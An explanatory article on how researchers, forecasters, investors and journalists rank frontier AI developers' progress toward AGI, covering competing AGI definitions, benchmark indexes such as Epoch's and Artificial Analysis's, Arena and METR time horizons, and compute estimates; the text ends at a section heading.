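# How analysts rank the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence

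## Who ranks AGI developers, and what do they mean by being ahead?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work humans can do. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Researchers call them frontier developers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has noted that several of them have said they intend to build AGI. Researchers, forecasters, investment analysts, campaign groups and journalists all rank these companies, often in different orders. They differ partly because developers publish little about their strongest models. Rankers also ask different questions, and the developers do not agree on what they are trying to build.

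### What AGI means to the companies building it

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026). The term has never had a single technical meaning.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This requires both a broad range of ability and enough independence to work without a person directing each step. The definition does not specify which tasks count as economically valuable or how many of them make up "most", a gap that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also points out.

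Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, defines AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*). This requires AI only to match people at mental tasks, whereas OpenAI's definition requires it to outperform them at paid work. A system that equalled people on most mental tasks but needed constant supervision would arguably meet DeepMind's definition and fail OpenAI's.

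DeepMind researchers have also published a graded scale, *Levels of AGI*. According to the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th. DeepMind's plan for making AGI safe, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), addresses the 99th-percentile level. Even within one company, then, "AGI" can mean a system that matches the median skilled adult or one that matches the top 1%.

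An agreed test could settle the matter, and several groups have proposed one. Burnell and colleagues, writing from DeepMind in March 2026, divided human cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. They would give the same private tasks for each faculty to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then work out what share of the adults the system beats. They judged existing benchmarks, the fixed sets of scored tasks that testers use to compare models, too patchy for the job. They set no pass mark, and they thought even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny. A rival proposal, *A Definition of AGI* (2025), takes a well-educated adult as the standard and adapts psychologists' tests of human ability. On that scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, which OpenAI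 released in 2025, scored 57%, with long-term memory among the weakest areas.

The lack of a test for AGI once mattered a great deal to OpenAI's finances. Under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest early backer, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how this clause changed. According to press reports from December 2024, the companies had defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 they agreed that a panel of independent experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*. Willison takes this to be the end of the clause.

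The question came up again on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, as Fried reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's launch materials did not formally claim to have reached AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

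In one test set-up, Astra had come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation that runs the benchmark, declined to draw Brockman's conclusion. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it called the result a major milestone but added "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and goals and the real world does not. ARC Prize uses a third definition of AGI: the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

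Google DeepMind described AGI as close but not yet here, as Constantin reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026). In an interview published in August, its co-founder Demis Hassabis had said AGI was two to three years away. In December 2025 he had said five to ten years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. His test for AGI is demanding. He asks whether an AI with only the knowledge available in 1901 could make Einstein's discoveries of 1905, as the Brazilian magazine Exame describes in *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). Brockman's and Hassabis's remarks appeared only about a month apart, so much of the difference between "now" and "2028 or 2029" probably comes from what each man would count as AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reaches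 the same view of AGI forecasts in general.

Some analysts would stop treating AGI as a finish line. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI is far better at some tasks than at others, so its abilities will not all reach human level together and there will be no single moment when AGI arrives. It suggests that tracking a few dangerous abilities would be more useful, such as advanced cyberattack, expert virology and fully automated AI research.

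Nobody can measure how far a developer is from AGI, but analysts can compare developers on quantities such as test scores or chips. The quantity they choose strongly affects which developer ranks first.

### The developers in the rankings

Most rankings include five American developers: OpenAI; Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff and makes the Claude models; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook; and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. xAI is now called SpaceXAI, so older rankings use the earlier name.

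The Chinese developers that rankers most often include are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. All four have released open-weight models, meaning they published the numbers the models learned in training, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. The strongest American models are closed, so customers can reach them only through the developer or its partners. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, reported in *Leading AI companies* in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on its index of cyber skills, at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Chinese models have entered the top five on general leaderboards. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* treats it as an open question whether one will take first place and hold it.

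### Four meanings of "ahead"

Being ahead most often means having the best released model. Outsiders can buy or download these models and test them, so evidence is plentiful, but it goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's chief executive reportedly declared a "code red" inside the company after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 and beat ChatGPT in key categories, according to DW. Within a few days of each other in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each presented a new model as the world's best.

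A developer can also be ahead because it has the best internal model, one it may use itself but has not released. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra to add safety testing, and during that period rankings based on public models reflected an older OpenAI model. OpenAI later abandoned the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

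Other analysts look at who has the most resources for building the next model: staff, money, data and, above all, compute, the computing power used to research, train and run models. OpenAI, for example, trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips at a single site in Texas. A lead in resources is evidence that a developer's future models will be ahead, but it can mislead because developers differ in how well they use their resources.

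The hardest thing to judge is which developer is most likely to reach AGI first. That forecast depends on all the evidence above, a guess about how fast each developer will improve, and the forecaster's definition of AGI. OpenAI's Charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. It gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. To keep this promise, OpenAI would have to rank itself against its rivals by how likely each is to reach AGI first, without an agreed test of AGI.

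Which developer is ahead can depend on what is being measured. In *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, published early that year, a forecaster at the prediction company FutureSearch ranked five American developers on several criteria. Anthropic came first for the quality of its models and last for compute, while Google came first for compute and second for models. The forecaster picked Anthropic as the overall leader for the end of 2026, judging that its skilled staff and use of AI to speed up research would outweigh its shortage of chips. This pick concerned the general quality of each company's AI systems, and the forecaster made no claim about who would reach AGI.

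### Who does the ranking

Measurement groups track what models can do now and what goes into making them. Epoch AI keeps databases of models, compute, staff and revenue. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, runs many benchmarks and combines the results into an index that gives each model a single score. Arena, formerly LMArena, shows users two anonymous answers to the same question and ranks models by their votes. METR measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete by itself, based on how long they take humans. These groups mostly rank released models, and their results can contradict a developer's own account. When Brockman made his remarks about AGI, Astra ranked behind models from Anthropic and Meta on the Artificial Analysis index, as Live Science noted.

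Forecasters such as FutureSearch predict which company will lead at some future date. They rely on judgement more than the measurement groups do, but anyone can check a dated forecast later.

Investment analysts want to know which company is worth its price, and their rankings can look very strange to a reader who is thinking about AGI. Rolfes (2026), in *Ranking the AI Giants*, scored five private companies for the investment data firm PitchBook on the quality of their businesses:

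| Company | Score out of 10 | Valuation, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Databricks | 8.7 | $134 billion |
| Anthropic | 7.4 | $380 billion |
| xAI | 5.4 | $250 billion |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | $840 billion |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2.3 | $32 billion (April 2025 funding round) |

The winner, Databricks, mainly sells software for storing and processing data. Google and Meta are missing because nobody can invest in their AI work separately from the rest of the company. These choices make sense as advice to a private investor, and Rolfes explains them openly, but the ranking gives almost no indication of who will build AGI. Investors evidently used other criteria, since they gave the highest valuation to OpenAI, which came fourth.

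Safety raters, many of them campaign groups, judge how responsibly each developer behaves. The best-known example is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Much of their assessment covers the developer's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Under DeepMind's framework, for example, staff test whether a model could cause severe harm and, if it could, add security measures and limits on use. OpenAI applied its framework to Astra, the first model it judged to have reached the "critical" level for cyberattack skills, and restricted the strongest of those skills to a small group of trusted testers.

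Journalists usually want to name a single winner, and they rely on other people's measurements to do it. In March 2026, Exame (2026) reported that there was no consensus on who was closest to AGI, gave Google DeepMind a slight edge because of its results on an ARC-AGI benchmark, and described Anthropic as the leader in "safe AGI". Six months later, OpenAI held the record on the newest version of that benchmark. By October, a reporter for the International Business Times had concluded that the question could not yet be answered. The publication's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* points out that a benchmark lead, higher revenue and wider adoption by companies are different kinds of victory, and that none of the four developers had stated in any filing which kind would count as winning.

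## How do test scores become a ranking of developers?

Raw benchmark scores are not enough to rank developers. Testers rarely run every model on every benchmark, and 60% on a hard benchmark can reflect more ability than 90% on an easy one. A plain average would favour developers whose models were tested on easier benchmarks. To deal with this, Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis combine a model's results on many benchmarks into one number, called a composite index. Arena bases its scores on human votes, and METR uses the time people need to finish a task. All four groups place models on a scale first, and the developers' ranking is then worked out from their models' positions.

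### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index adapts a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability, C, which is its score on the index. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, on the same scale, and a slope, a. The score to expect from a model on a benchmark, as a fraction between 0 and 1, is:

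score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

When a benchmark's difficulty D equals a model's capability C, the formula gives a score of 50%. The score climbs towards 100% as C rises above D and falls towards zero as C drops below it. The slope sets how fast the score changes.

Epoch's example uses two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. For a model with a capability of 150, C − D is 150 − 145.4 = 4.6. On WeirdML, a(C − D) is 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.37, which gives an expected score of 59%. On ARC-AGI, it is 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.97, which gives 72%.

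| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A steep benchmark separates models of similar ability well, but only near its own difficulty. By the same formula, models at 120 and 130 would both score under 4% on ARC-AGI, too close to distinguish them reliably. On WeirdML they would score about 12% and 23%.

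Nobody can observe C, D or a directly, so Epoch estimates them all at once by finding the values that best reproduce the recorded scores. Models that have taken several benchmarks let Epoch put the benchmarks on a common scale. If the same ten models average 80% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the second must be harder, and a new model that has taken only the second can still be placed on that scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the approach, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. Two of its five authors worked at Google DeepMind, which also funded the work.

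Epoch now uses a Bayesian version of this method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model. It publishes their average and an interval that should contain the true value with 90% probability. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because scores near zero or 100% give little information about its ability.

The formula depends only on the difference between C and D. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would not change any prediction, so Epoch has to fix the scale. It sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between them. These two anchors have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Among the strongest models, intervals tend to be wider the further a model scores above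 GPT-5. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, the interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which scores close to an anchor, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, then the highest-scoring model.

Epoch AI warns that developers may report only their more flattering results and may train models to do well on particular tests. It tries to limit the bias from selective reporting by running some benchmarks itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards. It also recalculates all its estimates whenever new data arrive, so a model's score can change slightly even when the model has not.

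### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis chooses the importance of each test itself, where Epoch's statistics infer it from the data. Version 5.0.1 of its index covers four categories, each worth 25%, and nine tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets out the weights:

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
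| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Tasks from multi-week business projects with thousands of files | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Office workflows across several business apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks at a computer's command line | 10% |
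| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work at the command line | 15% |
| Science | CritPt (hard subset) | Research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with credit for not inventing answers | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Expert exam questions in many subjects | 10% |

The index is the weighted average of the nine results. Most are already percentages, but part of the AA-Briefcase result comes from AI judges that compare two models' work and choose the better one. Artificial Analysis uses judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce any bias a judge might have towards its own company's models. It turns the outcome into an Elo rating, as used in chess, then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to get a number between 0 and 1. A lead of 100 Elo points therefore adds 5 percentage points to the test result and, after the 15% weight, 0.75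 points to the index.

The weights can decide which of two closely matched models ranks first. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis had the two strongest models, OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, level at 53. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* reported that Astra led by 12 points on Terminal-Bench-Science (64.6% to 52.6%), while Fable 5.1 led by 7.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam, the parent of HLE-Diamond (65.0% to 57.2%). Moving ten percentage points of weight from the exam to the science test would shift the gap in Astra's favor by 0.10 × (12 + 7.8), or about two index points, which would break the tie. This figure is only an illustration, because the exam scores come from runs in which the models had tools, which Artificial Analysis does not allow on its version.

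Small tests also have a large effect. The physics test has only 40 problems and 10% of the weight, so each problem is worth a quarter of an index point. A model that reliably solved four more would gain a full point, which is more than some first-placed models' lead over the next. Statistics can't determine the correct weights. Weighting the four categories equally is a reasonable judgement about what matters, but a customer who only wants code written could reasonably prefer different weights.

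### Arena's ratings from human votes

Arena ranks models using its users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers, with no answer key to check the votes against. It has to combine millions of votes into one list, even though most pairs of models have been compared only a limited number of times and some have never been compared.

It uses the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Each model has a rating, R, and the probability that model A beats model B is:

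P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch uses, with the opponent's rating in place of the benchmark's difficulty. Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A 100-point lead gives the higher-rated model a 64% chance, and a 400-point lead gives it a 91% chance. Arena chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable.

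The formula lets Arena rank models that have never been compared directly. If A wins two votes for every one that B wins, the formula puts A about 120 points above B. If B does equally well against C, then A is about 240 points above C and should win four out of five votes against it. This assumes that voters' preferences put the models in a single order, but voters may prefer A's code and C's jokes.

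Gaps that look large on the leaderboard can mean little in practice. On Arena's web development board in September 2026, Journal du Net recorded 1,797 for Astra and 1,762 for Fable 5.1. A 35-point lead means voters would pick Astra's work over Fable 5.1's about 55 times in 100. A different developer led Arena's board for AI agents at around the same time. Fable 5.1 ranked first there, though with overlapping error margins, according to a comparison by the marketing-data company Improvado.

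Votes measure whether people like the result, which the fixed tests miss. They are weaker evidence about difficult work, because a voter who cannot solve a problem may not notice that the better-looking answer is wrong. Epoch leaves Arena-style ratings out of its index because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

### METR's time horizons

METR's measure uses the most intuitive unit, human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

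METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs a model on the same tasks and records how often it succeeds on each. Success usually falls as tasks get longer, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to the success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% horizon. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. Epoch's method has the same form, but it infers a task's difficulty from the models' scores instead of from human timings.

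*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, twice the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 two months earlier.

That result is much weaker as a ranking than it looks. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to show where its ability ended. Epoch AI's index suggests a smaller gap. When Epoch launched the index, it found that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. Opus 4.6 scored 1.7 points more than GPT-5.2, which would make its horizon only about a quarter longer, or 7 to 8 hours, well within METR's interval.

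The problem grew as models improved. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached the upper limit of METR's range, roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, but elsewhere the assumption held up fairly well. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This matters for judging how fast AI has progressed, but less for comparing today's leading developers, because their models all have horizons of hours, where the assumption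 holds up better.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes a broader criticism, arguing that METR timed too few people from too narrow a group, and that its tasks are unlike real jobs because a computer can score them automatically, they involve no colleagues, and mistakes have minor consequences. These are good reasons not to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to replace a worker for 12 hours, but they matter less for a ranking. If METR's human timings are all too long, every model's horizon is too long, but the order of the models stays much the same.

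METR responded to some of these limits on 20 November 2026 with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with open-ended tasks that call for judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models continued to improve exponentially on work that a computer can check, but did worse when they had to use judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A developer's model can therefore have a long time horizon even if the developer is still some way from automating the research that would help it pull ahead.

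### From models to developers, and from points to months

Most analysts rank a developer by its best released model. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) ranked developers this way in July, when six had a model above 50 on the version of the index then in use. Anthropic scored 60, OpenAI 59, Moonshot 57, SpaceXAI (the former xAI) 54, and Z.ai and Meta 51 each. This method makes sense for judging what a developer can build, but it ignores price and makes a developer's rank depend heavily on when it last released a model.

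Analysts often convert index points into time because points mean little to most readers. Epoch AI found that the highest score on its index had risen at a nearly constant rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. Dividing a gap in points by 14 therefore gives the gap in years, so a developer 7 points behind is six months behind. The table applies this to Epoch's scores as of 1 September 2026, using each developer's best model.

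| Developer | Best model | Score | 90% interval | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 | under 1 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 155.2 to 159.6 | 5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 154.6 to 158.3 | 5 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 154.5 to 158.3 | 5 |
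| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 153.5 to 157.2 | 6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 153.4 to 157.8 | 6 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 150.2 to 154.0 | 9 |

Anthropic and OpenAI were clearly ahead of the rest. The order from Moonshot down to Meta is much less certain, because those six scores lie within about two points of each other and each interval is four or five points wide. An uncertainty of five points is equivalent to about four months.

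Google's position shows how release dates affect a ranking. Its best model on the list came from Flash, its line of faster and cheaper models, and its last large model dated from February. Less than two months later, Google announced a large model, Gemini 4 Carbon, that went to the top of the Artificial Analysis index.

Another way to measure the lag is from the date when Epoch's trend line passed a developer's score. The line passed Kimi K3's 157.3 around 10 February 2026, and Moonshot released the model on 16 July, so by this measure Moonshot was five months behind on release day. The lag then grows by a month each month until the developer releases a better model. By 1 September it was almost seven months.

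The conversion lets analysts check claims by developers and journalists. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, the company said it was three to six months behind the frontier, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Epoch gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro a score of 149.2, a level the trend line had passed in mid-July 2025, about nine months earlier. A week before DeepSeek's release, Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* had put the American lead over China at about seven months. That estimate fits Epoch's data better, since the strongest Chinese model that April, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, was about seven and a half months behind the trend.

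These figures may understate how far the Chinese developers trail. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively. The same gap in points would also amount to fewer months if the leaders' progress sped up.

### Who has led, and by how much

Thirteen models set a new record on Epoch's index between September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, and 1 September 2026. OpenAI made ten of them, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one. OpenAI held the record for about five-sixths of the period. Google DeepMind held it for 16 days in spring 2025 and for another 23 days after releasing Gemini 3 Pro later that year. Anthropic took it on 9 June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and still held it on 1 September.

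The record passed from one company to another five times, and the new holder never beat the old record by more than 2.8 points, which is less than two and a half months of progress at the usual rate. The most recent change was the narrowest. Fable 5 scored 162.5, with an interval of 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, with an interval of 159.0 to 164.9. If the errors in the two scores were independent and followed a bell curve, Fable 5 would have about a 61% chance of being the more capable model. Epoch estimates all the models together, so their errors are probably correlated to some extent, which would raise that chance but still leave the lead uncertain. In June, news reports treated a one-point margin as a change of leader. ProPakistani, for instance, reported it as 161 to 160 and as Anthropic's first lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024.

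The two main indexes also had different leaders in late May 2026. Artificial Analysis had Anthropic first. A copy of its table dated 31 May, in lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), gives Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 61 and GPT-5.5 a score of 60. The Decoder's June report, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, is consistent with this. It gives Fable 5 a score of 64.9, which is 5.7% above Opus 4.8 and about five points above GPT-5.5. On Epoch's index, OpenAI held the record at the end of May. Epoch's September data gives GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7 and Opus 4.8 157.7, a gap of four points, or more than three months.

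Part of the disagreement comes from which version of a model each group counted. GPT-5.5 Pro, a more powerful version of GPT-5.5, is not among the top ten entries in the Artificial Analysis table. If Epoch's ranking used the ordinary GPT-5.5, OpenAI's lead over Opus 4.8 would shrink from four points to 0.9, and the intervals would overlap. When the same versions are compared, the two companies are about a point apart on each index, with a different company ahead on each. Neither margin is large enough to show which company was ahead.

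Similar disagreements continued for the rest of the year. In mid-July, Google had no model above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, so it ranked below Z.ai, SpaceXAI and Meta. In Epoch's data, Google's best model at the time scored slightly higher than any model from those three. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first, with a score of 63. Epoch ranked it third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro but less than a point below the leader. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reported that Astra and Fable 5.1 were tied on the Artificial Analysis index in September, after a change of tests. Astra was ahead on Epoch's index at that time, according to Improvado.

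By late October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Zvi's *AI #192*. Google led for about two weeks, until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place in November with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, matched Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index and scored three points lower on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, was only a small improvement over Carbon, which probably left Google third on the Artificial Analysis index in late November 2026, behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

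OpenAI, by contrast, reported that its model scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. OpenAI's model had scores for all 122 tasks, but Anthropic's had scores for only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine that used a substitute model. With many tests to choose from, a developer can usually find one on which its model leads.

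### Can one number rank uneven abilities?

Both indexes assume that models can be ranked in a single order. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false, since no one number can fully describe what a model can do, but defend it as the simplest one worth trying. They found it worked well for most benchmarks. On those with more than 40 scores, the single capability number accounted for about 81% of the variation on average. It also tracked METR's time horizons closely, although Epoch had not used METR's data to build it.

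The exceptions differ by company. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than predicted. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic trains more for code and Google more for images. If so, the overall winner depends partly on how many coding tests and how many image tests an index includes.

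In the summer of 2026, researchers outside Epoch rebuilt the index with four capability numbers for each model. They also included groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as test-takers. The statistics sorted the benchmarks into four kinds of skill:

- abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI, which the researchers named fluid intelligence
- scientific knowledge and reasoning
- agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out step by step
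- older question-and-answer tests

Leading models beat every human group on scientific knowledge. On fluid intelligence, they had probably passed the average adult but remained behind the experts. No single scale could show both results. The four-number version was also much better than a one-number version at predicting scores that the researchers had held back.

That is strong evidence against using one number to compare models with people, and weaker evidence against using it to compare developers. Most of the awkward cases arise because people do well on abstract puzzles and badly on specialist science, while models tend to do the opposite. The models resemble one another far more than they resemble people, so one scale suits them better. Some of the improvement in prediction probably comes from fitting the human groups.

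Ranking developers on four scales would have its own problems. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-takers and benchmarks, and without extra assumptions their calculations gave different answers each time. To get a stable result, they assumed that each new release in a family, such as OpenAI's main GPT models, was better than the last unless the data showed otherwise. That is usually true, but it means that a developer's newest model gets some credit before anyone has tested it thoroughly. The researchers could also say little about the newest models' skill on the older tests, because nobody had run those models on the benchmarks that define it.

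Indexes for narrower fields avoid some of these difficulties. Epoch AI publishes them for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, all on the same scale as the main index. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is better at mathematics than its overall score suggests. The software ranking may be more informative than the overall one for someone who thinks that automated AI research will decide who reaches AGI first.

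## How do analysts compare computing power, staff and money?

Test scores describe models that developers have already built. To judge the next model, analysts look at compute, staff, money and, increasingly, AI systems that do part of the research. Compute matters for future models because developers use much of it to try out ideas. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* summarises press reports that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments rather than for final training runs or serving customers.

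Developers rarely publish these inputs. Analysts estimate them from electricity use, cloud bills, company filings and satellite images of data centres, so the estimates usually have wide ranges.

### Owned compute and used compute

Developers use different kinds of chip, so analysts need a common unit. Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. To convert other chips, it divides the peak number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second by the H100's figure, according to its *AI Chip Users* (2026). Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. The chips' relative performance in practice can differ.

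Analysts also have to decide whose chips to count. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use and rent them from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. A ranking by ownership would put both developers near zero and would credit Google with chips that Anthropic is using. Google probably owns more AI compute than any other company, but Google DeepMind gets only part of it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) works out that part for the end of 2025:

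| Step | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips Google owned | 4.98 million H100e | 4.25 to 5.85 million |
| Share installed and running | 69% | 55% to 88% |
| Chips running | 3.42 million H100e | 2.62 to 4.55 million |
| Google DeepMind's share of those | 46% | 32% to 67% |
| Google DeepMind's compute | 1.58 million H100e | 1.01 to 2.55 million |

Only 69% of the chips were running because installation takes weeks or months and Google was buying quickly. DeepMind's share is the hardest part to estimate. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents chips to other companies and sells businesses access to Gemini. Epoch guesses that Gemini took 35% of the cloud half and that DeepMind took 57% of the other half, with the rest of that half going to advertising, search and other Google products. Averaging the two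 percentages gives DeepMind a 46% share.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that mainly covers shared AI research, close to OpenAI's $19 billion for research and development. DeepMind also pays less for its chips. Epoch takes these two facts as mild evidence that DeepMind had computing power equivalent to about a million Nvidia H100 chips for research alone.

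Meta owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million Nvidia H100 chips, but it uses a large part of them to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch's central guess is that about half of Meta's running chips went to its AI laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

### How Epoch estimated OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute

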